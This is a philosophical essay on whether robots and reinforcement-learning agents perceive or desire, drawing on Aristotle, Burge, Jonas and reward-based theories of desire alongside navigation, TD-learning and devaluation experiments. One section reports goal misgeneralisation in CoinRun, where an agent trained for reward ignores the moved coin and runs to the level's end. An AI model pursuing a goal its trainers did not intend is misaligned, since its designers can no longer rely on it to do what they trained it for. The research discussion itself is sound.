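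Perceiving is like using knowledge, except that the senses cannot start on their own. An animal has them from birth, but a colour or a sound must set them to work. Aristotle compares them to fuel, which does not burn until something lights it.

This excludes photographic film, because light changes the film for good and each frame can record a scene only once, whereas an eye is ready to see again. But a digital camera is also ready again after each picture. The stages of knowing have counterparts in a machine too: an untrained neural network, a trained one that is switched off, and a trained one that is running. An engineer can easily test whether a sensor still works after use, but the test doesn't show that the machine is exercising a power to perceive rather than a power to turn light into numbers.

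In *De Anima* II.12, Aristotle says that a sense receives "the sensible forms of things without the matter", as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring but none of its gold. He explains why plants do not perceive, although they are alive and can become warmer or colder. An organ of touch is in a middle state between hot and cold, so it can detect what is hotter or colder than itself. A violent stimulus can destroy a sense by upsetting this balance, much as rough playing puts a lyre out of tune. Plants have no such middle state, so heat warms them without their perceiving it.

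The comparison with wax makes receiving form without matter sound too easy. A camera takes in a chair's colour without its wood, but so does a puddle that reflects the chair. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, proposed a much stricter reading, on which the change in perceiving just is becoming aware of the object, and only psychological terms can describe it. Bowin replies in *De anima ii 5 on the Activation of the Senses* that nothing Aristotle says in that chapter requires this reading. If Bowin is right, perceiving may involve a physical change worth looking for.

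*Reception of Forms without the Matter and Its Unmoved Causes*, a chapter on Aristotle's theory, describes such a middle state. When you hold an ice cube, your flesh passes the cooling on to the organ of touch rather than gradually becoming as cold as the ice. The organ counteracts the cooling, and this reaction measures how cold the ice is. The coldness is then present in the organ as a quality of the ice, not of the organ. One kind of accelerometer works on a similar principle. A circuit pushes back on a small weight to keep it centred, and the force required gives the acceleration. So a machine can have something like Aristotle's middle state. According to the chapter, the soul governs the reaction in an animal. No test of the accelerometer will show whether its circuit does anything comparable.

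Aristotle argues in III.2 that sight itself makes us aware that we are seeing. If a separate sense perceived sight, another would have to perceive that sense, and so on. He adds that we tell darkness from light by sight even when we are not seeing anything. An engineer can test a robot for a modest version of this by covering its cameras on one occasion and turning off the lights on another. A robot that stops for cleaning in the first case and switches on a lamp in the second can distinguish a fault in its sight from a dark room, though producing a fault code falls far short of being aware of seeing.

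The same chapter argues that whatever tells white from sweet must be a single thing that perceives both at once. If I taste the sugar while you look at it, neither of us thereby perceives that white differs from sweet. This too is partly testable, because an engineer can find out whether a robot's camera and microphone feed one process that compares them or two separate controllers.

Phantasia, the subject of De Anima III.3, occurs in dreams and can conflict with belief. The sun looks a foot across even to people convinced it is larger than the inhabited earth. A robot facing a mirror can be in an outwardly similar state, because its cameras keep indicating a room behind the glass after its map has marked the spot as a wall. In Smith's text, ants, bees and grubs lack phantasia, which is hard to reconcile with an ant's ability to run straight home to a nest it cannot see.

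Aristotle also defines phantasia as a movement that results from the actual exercise of a sense. A stored image or map therefore counts as phantasia only if perceiving produced it. Tests can show that a machine stores and uses information about absent things without showing that it ever perceived them.

### Burge's criterion: one size at two distances

The philosopher Tyler Burge draws a similar line, without mentioning souls, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where he separates perception from the mere registration of information by the senses. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his description of perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation". "Objectified" means, roughly, that the state concerns how a thing is and not just how it is stimulating the senses at that moment. The mark of such a state is *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to track a property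 that stays the same, such as size, shape or colour, while the stimulation it causes changes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in his summary of the book that a perceiver can do this without language and without understanding what makes something the kind of object it is.

Suppose a robot has two cameras side by side, with a gap *B* of 0.1 m between them and a focal length *f* of 600 pixels. A chair of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height in the image of

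*h* = *fH*/*Z*.

If a chair 0.9 m high measures 270 pixels in a camera's image at 2 m, it measures 135 pixels at 4 m. A child's chair 0.45 m high also measures 135 pixels at 2 m, so image height alone cannot distinguish a small chair nearby from a large one further away.

The second camera provides the missing information. The chair appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and engineers call this shift the *disparity*:

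*d* = *fB*/*Z*.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the distance, which leaves

*H* = *B* × *h*/*d*.

| Chair | Distance | Image height | Disparity | Calculated height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size | 2 m | 270 pixels | 30 pixels | 0.9 m |
| Full-size | 4 m | 135 pixels | 15 pixels | 0.9 m |
| Child's | 2 m | 135 pixels | 30 pixels | 0.45 m |

As the robot approaches the full-size chair, everything in its images changes, but the calculated height stays the same. If the program uses that height to decide, for example, whether the robot can fit under the seat, the robot has size constancy, at least for objects whose edges it can match between the two images. It may find nothing to match on a blank white wall.

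A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs and picks a new direction roughly at random after each. When the concentration of a food chemical has been rising, it tends to delay the next turn, so on average it drifts towards the food. To do this it only has to compare the concentration at its surface now with the concentration a few seconds ago. A strong source far away and a weak one nearby can produce the same readings, and the bacterium cannot tell them apart. By Burge's criterion, it registers the chemical without perceiving the food. It does respond in much the same way to the same proportional rise at very different background levels, which looks a little like constancy, but it is still responding to a pattern of change at its own surface.

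The ant is a harder case. It allows for its longer strides at higher speeds, so it measures a distance correctly whether it walks slowly or runs. That corrects for changing stimulation, but the ant is measuring its own journey, and a good odometer could do the same. Its vision is a better test of constancy. Suppose an ant has learned that its nest lies a certain distance from a post, and someone replaces the post with one twice as tall and twice as wide. An ant that only matches the size of the image will search about twice as far from the post, whereas one that tracks real size and distance will search at the old distance, or perhaps not accept the new post.

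*Origins of Perception* (Burge, 2010) sets a condition that complicates the view that a robot with depth cameras perceives and the bacterium does not. According to the abstract of a translation, explaining perception requires reference to what a state represents and to the conditions under which it is accurate, and Burge rejects theories that reduce mental representation to functional or informational processing. An engineer might say that the robot misjudged the chair as 96 cm high. But the engineer could also explain the result without mentioning accuracy, by saying that the disparity came out as 28 pixels instead of 30 and the formula calculated the height from that. A defender of the robot will ask why we could not explain an eye the same way, given enough physiology. Burge's answer depends on what vision science needs in order to explain animals, and it isn't obvious that this answer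 settles whether robots perceive.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) defend the *enactive* approach, which offers a different way to judge the robot. It treats perceiving as a skill of engaging with the world, whose quality does not depend on having an accurate inner model of that world. Seeing is partly understanding how things will look as one moves. Someone who takes this approach would check whether the robot shifts sideways when a chair leg might be a shadow, and whether it responds sensibly to what it then detects. Rafiee and Sutton think that *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward, comes closer to this than most AI methods because the system learns from the effects of its actions. They add that it does not capture everything enactive thinkers mean by experience.

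### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A reinforcement learning experiment shows how much a trained system can learn about its surroundings, and how hard it is to tell what it does with that information. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents with no vision or collision sensor to cross digital copies of real houses. At each step an agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° either way or stop. It received the coordinates of its goal and its own current position and heading, so it did not have to do its own path integration. Agents were rewarded for making progress towards the goal and reaching it, and nothing in the network's design favoured maps.

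In houses they had not seen before, the agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95.1% of trips. They scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% means taking the shortest path every time. The researchers compared them with a simple program that headed for the goal and followed any wall it hit, and that was told which way round each wall was better. The program always arrived, but it scored only 46% for efficiency. The agents' success depended on varied training. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the routes, and it succeeded every time there and failed every time in a new house.

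The researchers then examined the successful agents' memory. A simple classifier could use it to detect whether the last action had ended in a collision. Its accuracy was 98%, or 96% when it used only 10 of the 3,072 units. The agents had apparently learned to infer a collision when a step forward moved them less than usual. The researchers also trained a separate network, a *decoder*, to use an agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area around its route. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area that either covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network guided along the same route.

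Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. A botanist can read past droughts from a tree's rings, though the tree does not use that record. Traces of a floor plan might similarly be a by-product of the agent's steering. Decoders also add information of their own. When an agent had travelled along one wall, this decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needed some general information about how houses are laid out.

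In an *intervention*, researchers change something inside the system and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In one intervention, the researchers limited how many past steps the agents' memory could cover. With only the current step, the agents almost never arrived, and they improved as the memory lengthened, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of travel. So the agents depended on their distant past, though they could do so without having a map.

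In another test, the researchers copied an agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, trained to begin with such memories, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent cut out the first one's detours and scored 85.0% for efficiency. Second agents that began with a blank memory also did better than the original agent, so the transplanted memory explains only part of the improvement. It raised efficiency by 13 points compared with a blank memory. It helped just as much on the trip back from the goal to the start, when a wall that had been on the left was on the right. That is the closest the experiment comes to Burge's constancy, although it concerns memory and not a present sensory state.

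The transplant is strong evidence that the memory contains a usable layout, but the second agent was a different network with its own training, so its success doesn't show that the first agent steers by that layout. To show that, someone would have to alter the map during the first agent's own trip, for example by adding a wall that isn't there, and see whether the agent makes a detour. The role of the ten collision units would be easier to test. If the agent kept pushing at a wall when those units were silenced just after a bump, but not when ten other units were silenced, that would be good evidence that it uses the collision units to detect collisions.

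These findings come from small agents that lost their memory after every trip, so they can't be assumed to hold for other machines. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from agents with depth cameras, they found no conclusive evidence of maps, possibly because an agent that can see has easier ways to succeed. Intervening on a machine can also show that it uses information without showing that it perceives anything. For example, a toy robot stops backing away from walls if you cut the wire from its bumper switch, but this doesn't show that it ever felt them.

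### Whether perceiving requires awareness

Aristotle notes at the end of II.12 that air around something smelly becomes smelly without smelling anything. He asks what more smelling involves and suggests, in Smith's translation, "an observing of the result produced". If observing involves awareness, a machine to which nothing appears does not perceive, however well it sorts, tracks and remembers.

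Functionalists disagree. They hold that a state counts as a given kind of mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it leads to and how it connects with other states. On this view a robot sees a chair if the chair causes a state in it that distinguishes the chair from other things and is available for steering, remembering and comparing. Functionalists can include awareness in that role, understood for example as information reaching many processes at once, including those that monitor the robot itself. Or they can say that perception doesn't require awareness, and cite *blindsight*, a condition that can follow damage to the visual part of the brain. Some patients say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when asked to guess where a light is, they do far better than chance.

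Opponents reply that engineers can specify every step from the robot's pixels to its wheels without supposing that the chair appears to it, so the robot's success doesn't prove that anything does. They can also explain blindsight differently. Patients seldom reach unprompted for a glass in the blind area, so perhaps they only respond to what is there, as the thermostat responds to the candle, but in a more complex way.

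The functionalist can answer that failing to reach for the glass is itself a functional difference. A physiologist might also one day specify every step from a dog's retina to its legs without mentioning how the water looks to the dog. We would not conclude that the dog is blind, so a similar description of the robot cannot show that the robot is. I think this answer succeeds against anyone who claims to have proved that the robot perceives nothing, but it gives us no reason to believe that the robot perceives unless we already accept that perceiving is only a matter of function.

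De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, draws on the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas to argue that much of what animals do is observable psychological behaviour. Anyone can watch a dog circle a tree to get a look at a squirrel, for example. He rejects the assumption, which both sides often share, that perception is a hidden inner event which observers infer from bodily movement. He also insists that the whole dog sees, not its eye. Aristotle similarly held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the living being has mental states, not its soul. By this standard, a researcher who finds a map in one part of a network has not found a perceiver.

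De Haan's approach deals well with doubts about dogs but helps less with robots. An engineer can program a robot to circle a tree, and De Haan says that we learn psychological words from human life and extend them most easily to animals that live somewhat as we do. Aristotle links perceiving to feeling pleasure or pain, so signs that a robot feels either would be indirect evidence that it perceives.

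The dispute over whether perception requires awareness matters less to the insufficiency claim than to the absence claim. Even a functionalist can accept that the toy with the bumper switch perceives nothing, because its one signal has only one use. But a functionalist may already credit some perception to a robot with depth cameras and a well-used map. Someone who requires awareness will want evidence of it, and there is no agreement yet on how to collect that evidence.

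### Questions for a judge

| Question | How to find out | What "yes" supports | What "no" supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track a constant property through changing stimulation? | Show it a small object nearby and a large one further off that produce the same image size | Perception of that property, by Burge's criterion | It only registers stimulation, at least where that property is concerned |
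| Does a single process compare its senses? | Give its camera and microphone conflicting information | The unity that Aristotle requires of a perceiver | It may be several devices in one body |
| Does it distinguish a fault in its senses from a feature of the world? | Cover the cameras, then uncover them and turn off the lights | Self-monitoring, which functionalists may count towards awareness | It lacks even a functional version of perceiving that it sees |
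| Does it move in order to find out more? | Give it an ambiguous view and room to move | Perception, on the enactive view | It takes in signals without exploring |
| Can it act on things it no longer senses? | Hide the target | Memory, which is phantasia only if the machine perceives | It depends on present signals, though it might still perceive |
| Does it use the information that investigators decode? | Alter that part of its memory during a task | The information guides its behaviour | The information may be a by-product, or the investigators may have altered the wrong part |
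| Does anything appear to it? | No agreed test | Perception, even on the strictest reading of Aristotle | It only responds, unless perception can occur without awareness |

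## Judging whether it desires or only has a target

We have to look for desire separately from perception. If Aristotle was right that whatever perceives also has desires, anyone who grants that a robot with depth cameras perceives a chair must also grant that it wants things. Few people would accept that inference. The robot can track the chair's size without giving any sign that it prefers one chair to another or minds bumping into either.

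The vacuum cleaner has a target, the dock. Hans Jonas argued that no improvement in how a machine corrects its course would make it want its target.

### Jonas on what the torpedo lacks

Jonas published "A Critique of Cybernetics" in 1953 and included it in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology* that Jonas objected to the claim that feedback and information explain animal behaviour in exactly the same sense as they explain machine behaviour. He did not object to cybernetics as engineering.

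Jonas's argument begins with metabolism. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because the organism is distinct from its surroundings and yet depends on them. A plant's roots usually touch what it needs, but an animal's food is often somewhere else. Perception lets the animal detect the food, and movement lets it get there. This takes time, and the animal must keep going before there is anything to eat. For Jonas, it can do so because it feels its need as desire, or a danger as fear, and the feeling sustains its effort until it eats or escapes.

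The elements of animal life are perception, movement and feeling. Feedback theory has counterparts for only perception and movement. A homing torpedo has a sensor that detects the ship and a rudder that steers towards it, but nothing that corresponds to feeling. Hitting the ship, which destroys the torpedo, is no better for it than missing.

Jonas supports this with a thought experiment in which a human pilot steers the torpedo. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. A regulator that connects the sensor to the rudder then replaces the pilot. The regulator is one more mechanical part, which will run down like the others, and Jonas sees no reason to think that it or the torpedo as a whole has acquired the pilot's purpose. The torpedo still serves the purpose of whoever launched it. On this view, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were wrong to call the torpedo intrinsically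 purposeful, because they confused serving a purpose with having one.

Jonas also had an answer to how we know that a dog is different. "Life can only be known by life", he wrote. An observer who knew all of physics and nothing else would see the dog as a temporary meeting of physical processes. We can see more because we are living bodies and know what it is like to need something.

### What a defender of the machine can reply

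The thought experiment about the pilot is not fully persuasive. The torpedo might have a purpose even if its regulator has none, just as a dog has purposes although no single neuron in it does. A thing can also serve someone else's purpose while having its own. A sheepdog serves the farmer's purposes, but it also wants to chase the sheep. Jonas could concede both points, because his main reason for denying the torpedo a purpose is that it needs nothing.

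A cyberneticist could then offer to build a need into the machine. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has an internal variable that falls as its battery drains, and this makes the robot stop cleaning, ignore new dirt, accept riskier routes past the stairs and keep searching until it finds a charger. This state spans the time between lacking something and having it, which is the role Jonas gave to feeling. A functionalist will add that hunger is just a state with this role.

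A follower of Jonas can reply that the engineer has copied the effects of hunger without the reason for it. A vacuum cleaner with a flat battery is intact and will start again when someone charges it, but a starved dog is dead. This difference is important, but it concerns what the dog stands to lose rather than what it feels. The danger and the feeling can occur separately, as when a patient on a drip feels hungry but is in no danger of starving.

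Sachs agrees with Jonas that the torpedo's feedback does not give it a purpose, but he thinks another kind of circular causation would. Theoretical biologists describe this kind in their *organisational approach*: an organism's parts use energy from outside to produce and maintain one another, and so maintain the organism. Nothing in the torpedo makes or repairs the rudder. If having needs amounts to maintaining oneself in this way, biologists can study needs without Jonas's appeal to our inside knowledge of life. That appeal was a poor way to exclude machines, because knowing from the inside that we have needs does not reveal which other things lack them.

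Even Dennett, whose intentional stance readily allows us to attribute desires to machines, moved some way towards Jonas. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, Dennett suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts that care about things in simpler ways. The talk compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's goals shift when it gains or loses members, because they come from the members' own goals. A vacuum cleaner is like the corporation, since replacing its motor doesn't change its target. The simplest parts of a mind would have to care without having caring parts of their own, and the talk traces this basic caring to physical processes that keep each other going. Such processes are closer to metabolism than to steering, though the talk maintains that a non-biological system could in principle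 have this basic caring.

### Four theories of desire and one dock

Part of the disagreement is over what a desire is. When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery runs low and it heads for its dock, whether it wants to get there depends on which theory of desire we accept.

On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The vacuum cleaner is disposed to dock itself, from any room and around new obstacles, so on this theory it desires to be docked, unless "act" already means more than "move". By the same reasoning, the cistern has a desire too. The theory also doesn't fit people well. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, points out that people act out of duty rather than desire, and that they have desires about the past. A woman may want her grandfather to have survived the war, but she isn't disposed to do anything to bring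 that about.

According to Timothy Schroeder's *reward-based theory*, to desire a thing for its own sake is to have a capacity to represent it and to use that capacity to make it count as a reward. A reward, in this sense, is whatever drives a certain kind of learning, which in mammals involves the brain chemical dopamine. Schroeder treats actions and pleasant feelings as typical effects of desire. A vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed program learns nothing from docking, so on this theory it has no desire to dock, even if it docks reliably.

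Tan (2019), in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, argues that on the reward-based theory some reinforcement learning systems could have desires without emotions or a body, provided they can represent things. Haas prefers a broader version, on which desiring something means attributing either reward or expected future reward to it. This covers things that people want only as a means, as when someone may want to grind coffee beans just because it leads to coffee.

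A third theory holds that to desire something is to see it as good, or as something there is reason to pursue. Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle is similar. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he sees no good in it and doesn't even want to listen to anything. He is disposed to turn on radios, but it would be odd to say that this gives him any reason to do so. The vacuum cleaner is much like him, because its stored coordinates specify where the dock is but not what is good about being there. An engineer could label the dock "good", but the label would do nothing unless the program used it, for example to weigh docking against finishing the carpet. The usual objection to the theory is that babies and dogs seem to want things without being able to judge anything good.

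The fourth theory ties desire to felt pleasure and pain. Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a feeling its *valence*. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports a growing view that every desire, emotion and mood has valence. He considers whether valence is a command about one's experience ("more of this!") or a representation of something's adaptive value, and prefers the second account. If desire requires felt valence, the vacuum cleaner wants to dock only if the low battery, or the prospect of the dock, feels good or bad to it. A critic can object that people also want things with little feeling, such as to renew a passport before it expires.

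| Theory | Vacuum cleaner with a fixed program | Vacuum cleaner that learned to dock from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to bring something about | Wants to dock, if moving counts as acting | The same |
| Reward-based learning | Does not want to dock | May want to, if its own representation of docking drives the learning |
| Seeing something as good | Does not want to dock | Learning alone does not change this |
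| Felt pleasure and pain | Wants to dock only if it feels something | The same |

The first theory makes desire so easy to attribute that we still have to ask Jonas's question, reworded as whether it matters to the machine that it gets what it "wants". The reward-based theory is more interesting for machines, because engineers build systems that learn from something they call reward.

### One value update in numbers

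In reinforcement learning, the *reward* is a number the learner receives for a single step. The *value* of a place is the total reward the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. In Haas's example, drinking the coffee brings the reward, and grinding the beans has value.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner learns about a short hall. It starts at square A, moves to square B and then reaches the dock, where the trip ends. The engineer has set the reward at 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for any other move. One common method, *temporal-difference learning*, revises the value *V* of a square *s* whenever the robot moves from it to the next square *s′*:

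*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *γ* (say 0.9) makes later rewards count for less, and *α* (say 0.5) sets how far each trip changes the estimate. The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the value indicated by the robot's latest experience and the value it had stored.

All the values start at 0. On the first trip, the move from A to B changes nothing, because it brings no reward and B has no value yet. The move from B to the dock brings a reward of 1, so *V*(B) rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the move from A to B still brings no reward, but B now has a value, so

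*V*(A) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

After many trips *V*(B) approaches 1 and *V*(A) approaches 0.9. The robot has revised one prediction using a later one, without waiting for the trip to end. Haas compares this to a forecaster who on Monday predicts a 90% chance of rain for Saturday, on Tuesday predicts 60%, and lowers Monday's figure before Saturday comes.

A system can choose between moves by storing a value for each possible move in each square, updating it in much the same way, and picking the move with the highest value. Large systems use *deep* reinforcement learning instead of a table of values. A neural network represents the values, the rules for acting, or both, as *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes.

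This method has a parallel in the brain. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the prediction error. That discovery is some of the best evidence for Schroeder's theory as an account of desire in animals. It does not show that a machine using the same formula has whatever else makes an animal's learning a matter of desire.

In a longer hall, the learned values would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, moving away from the dock. A program that numbers the squares outwards from the dock on a map would put them in the same order. A robot that learned its numbers and a robot that worked them out from a map could therefore take identical routes for as long as they run. Both robots use their numbers in the same way, so anyone who thinks that only the first one wants to dock has to appeal to how it got its numbers or to what it would learn next.

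### Whether the machine wants its reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, suggest that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising expected total reward. This is a useful way to set up a learning problem, but it doesn't show that a trained system wants reward in the way a dog wants biscuits.

But the robot in the hall never gets anything like a biscuit. When it reaches the dock, the training program produces the number 1 and uses it to change another number. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin makes a similar point about a simple neural network in which signals flow only from input to output. The training program adjusts the network's connections according to the reward only after the network has processed an input and produced an output. The reward comes too late to affect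 how the network processed that input, so it cannot be the network's own evaluation of it.

A reward may have shaped a machine without being anything the machine pursues. Evolution shaped dogs in a roughly similar way. They like fat because ancestors that liked it left more offspring, but they aren't thinking about offspring when they eat. Still, a system that receives its reward as an input, or can work out how its trainers calculate it, may come to represent the reward and steer towards it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular system does this.

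For the reward-based theory, it also matters where the reward comes from. Haas cites a puzzle that Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. A video game awards points, but an animal receives no score from outside. The taste of an apple is just another sensation until the animal's own brain treats it as rewarding. Schroeder's definition requires something similar, because the desirer's own representation has to make the thing a reward. In the hall, the engineer's training program makes docking a reward. A defender of the robot could reply that the program is part of the robot. That may be reasonable when the program runs on board throughout the robot's life, but it is less so when the program runs in a laboratory and only a copy of the finished network is shipped.

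Training has stopped in a shipped copy of the robot, so the engineer can delete both the reward and the updating rule and the robot will still drive to the dock. On the disposition theory, it still wants to dock. On the reward-based theory, if it ever wanted to dock, it seems to have stopped when the engineer switched off the learning, although nobody watching it could tell. Some will see this as a reason to reject the reward-based theory, while others will say that the shipped robot has only a well-made habit.

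When a machine keeps learning after its reward changes, only some of its trained behaviour fades. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), researchers distorted the rewards of simulated agents during training to produce behaviour that they compared to psychiatric disorders, then removed the distortions. Behaviour that depended on a continuing distortion disappeared, but learned avoidance persisted, because an agent that stays away from a place never discovers that it has become safe. So a machine that keeps avoiding something long after the penalty has gone may lack new information rather than have a lasting aversion.

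### The coin that moved

Reward does not even determine what a machine's target will be. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the researchers rewarded the agent for getting it. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

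Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue something its trainers had not intended. The training levels did not separate getting the coin, reaching the end and simply moving right, so saying that the agent wanted to reach the end all along is a guess about which of these it had learned. Researchers would have to change the game further to find out.

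Brown and Young (2026) studied such changes systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object, such as a red cross, and others on one object and then another. The researchers then put each of 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

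The training did not require agents to choose consistently between these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to calculate a score for each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. These predictions were correct about 90% of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents were also still drawn to features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them, so the latest reward alone did not explain what the agents pursued.

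This is good evidence that such agents have stable targets that outlast the rewards that produced them, but consistency is weaker evidence of desire. A light-seeking vehicle of the kind Braitenberg imagined will always turn towards the brighter of two lamps at the same distance. Its "preferences" among lamps are therefore consistent, even though its control system is only two sensors and two wires.

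Other training methods are meant to make the agent's target match the designer's intention. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret in any level where the coin is in an unusual place, so a method that seeks out high-regret levels will keep training it on those. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when training approximately minimises the worst regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. Training an agent this way would make it get the coin more reliably without making it any more or less likely to want the coin.

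### The rats and the spoiled food

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it wants the food, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Either way it presses the lever and eats, so watching it do this doesn't show which explanation is right.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes a way to distinguish desiring something from only having a target. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The researchers then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to put some rats off the food they had worked for and a control group off the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but doing so produced nothing.

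The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the controls. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The rats with the aversion had also never pressed the lever and received food that disgusted them, because they developed it away from the lever and the final test supplied no food. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation* and behaviour that passes the test *goal-directed*.

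Adams reported the following year that rats with much more training were less sensitive to the change, as if pressing had become a habit. This effect is harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through very long training.

We can reproduce the distinction in the hall. Suppose the robot's stored values have settled at 0.9 for square A and 1 for square B, and the dock then becomes worthless. A *model-free* learner has only the stored values, so it sets off down the hall as before. The final test must give no feedback, because if the robot is still learning, its first wasted trip lowers *V*(B) from 1 to 0.5. A *model-based* learner stores separately that the hall leads to the dock and that the dock is worth 1. Once it has changed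 the dock's worth to 0, it recalculates the value of both squares as 0 and stays where it is.

A third kind of learner also passes the test, but without planning a route. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the *successor representation*, which stores how much time the learner can expect to spend in each place later and keeps the rewards separately. If the dock becomes worthless, the learner can therefore revalue square A at once. To tell this learner from a planner, an experimenter has to change the route instead of the reward. If the robot starts from B and finds the way to the dock blocked, a planner will take this into account when it next starts from A, but a learner with an old successor representation will still expect to reach the dock.

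### Running the test on a machine

Schulz and Scheuber explain how to carry out outcome devaluation on an artificial agent. They want to compare theories of compulsive behaviour, but much of their design also suits the question of desire. Adapted to a vacuum cleaner, the procedure could go like this:

1. Train copies of the robot to press two pads. The left pad opens a hatch to a charger, and the right pad opens a hatch to a station that empties its dust. Stop training some copies early and train others for much longer.
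2. Carry the robots to the charger several times, away from the pads, after altering it so that it drains their batteries. With a control group, spoil the emptying station instead.
3. Return each robot to the pads with both hatches locked and learning switched off, and count the presses.
4. Check separately that the robot now avoids the spoiled charger when it is right beside it, and that it still has the information about which pad leads where.

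If the robots that had the bad charger press the left pad less than the controls do, they are using the current value of the outcome. If they avoid the charger but keep pressing the pad, the pressing is a habit. The last step rules out two other explanations, that the charger never lost its value or that the robots have forgotten what the pads do.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour alone may be weak evidence, since a simple task can have many solutions. They recommend that researchers also silence the pathway linking the cue directly to the response, if they can identify one. This should make the agent sensitive to the outcome again if an overly strong habit was the problem, but not if the agent has only a poor record of which response leads to which outcome. Agents trained on human text are harder to test, because that text may include research on habits and spoiled rewards, and the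 agents may respond as that research would suggest.

They propose this experiment but don't report results from it. Artificial learners have already been through the procedure in a looser sense. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues modelled the brain's goal-directed and habitual systems as model-based and model-free controllers, which differ in just this way. But they chose those controllers to explain animal behaviour, so the result is unsurprising. Testing an agent that had learned how to choose through training would be more informative.

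Unlike the cistern, a machine that passed would have a stored evaluation of an outcome, which would affect its behavior through its knowledge of how to get that outcome. A functionalist could reasonably take this as evidence of desire. The test is less decisive for someone who thinks desire requires feeling, because a model-based program for the hall passes it by changing one number. Failing would not prove the absence of desire either, since a woman who drives to her old office out of habit on the first morning of a new job still wants to be at the new one.

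Many machine versions of the test also differ from the rat experiment in how the goal loses its value. Adams and Dickinson made the rats ill, and the rats developed an aversion to the food. An engineer who devalues a robot's dock by setting its value to zero does the revaluing for the robot. The altered charger is a fairer test because the robot has to discover the change and respond to it. But it will do so only if something in it lowers the charger's value when the battery drains, and in most robots an engineer will have built that in too.

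### Butlin's conditions for valence

Butlin asks which states of a machine could represent something as good or bad in the way that pleasant and unpleasant experiences do. He sets aside whether such experiences describe or command, the question Carruthers takes up, and concentrates on what the states do. In his proposal, such a state meets four conditions:

- It picks out something current or imagined, such as an action, a situation or a stimulus.
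- It motivates a response that amounts to evaluating that thing, such as continuing an action or avoiding a situation, perhaps by causing the system to learn.
- It contributes to further cognition and does not cause action directly. Butlin adds a question mark to this one.
- It is conscious.

The second condition excludes much trained behaviour. If an animal has been conditioned to turn left at a junction, the junction causes the turn, but turning left is not a way of being for or against the junction. Withdrawing from a rearing cobra, by contrast, amounts to a negative evaluation of the cobra.

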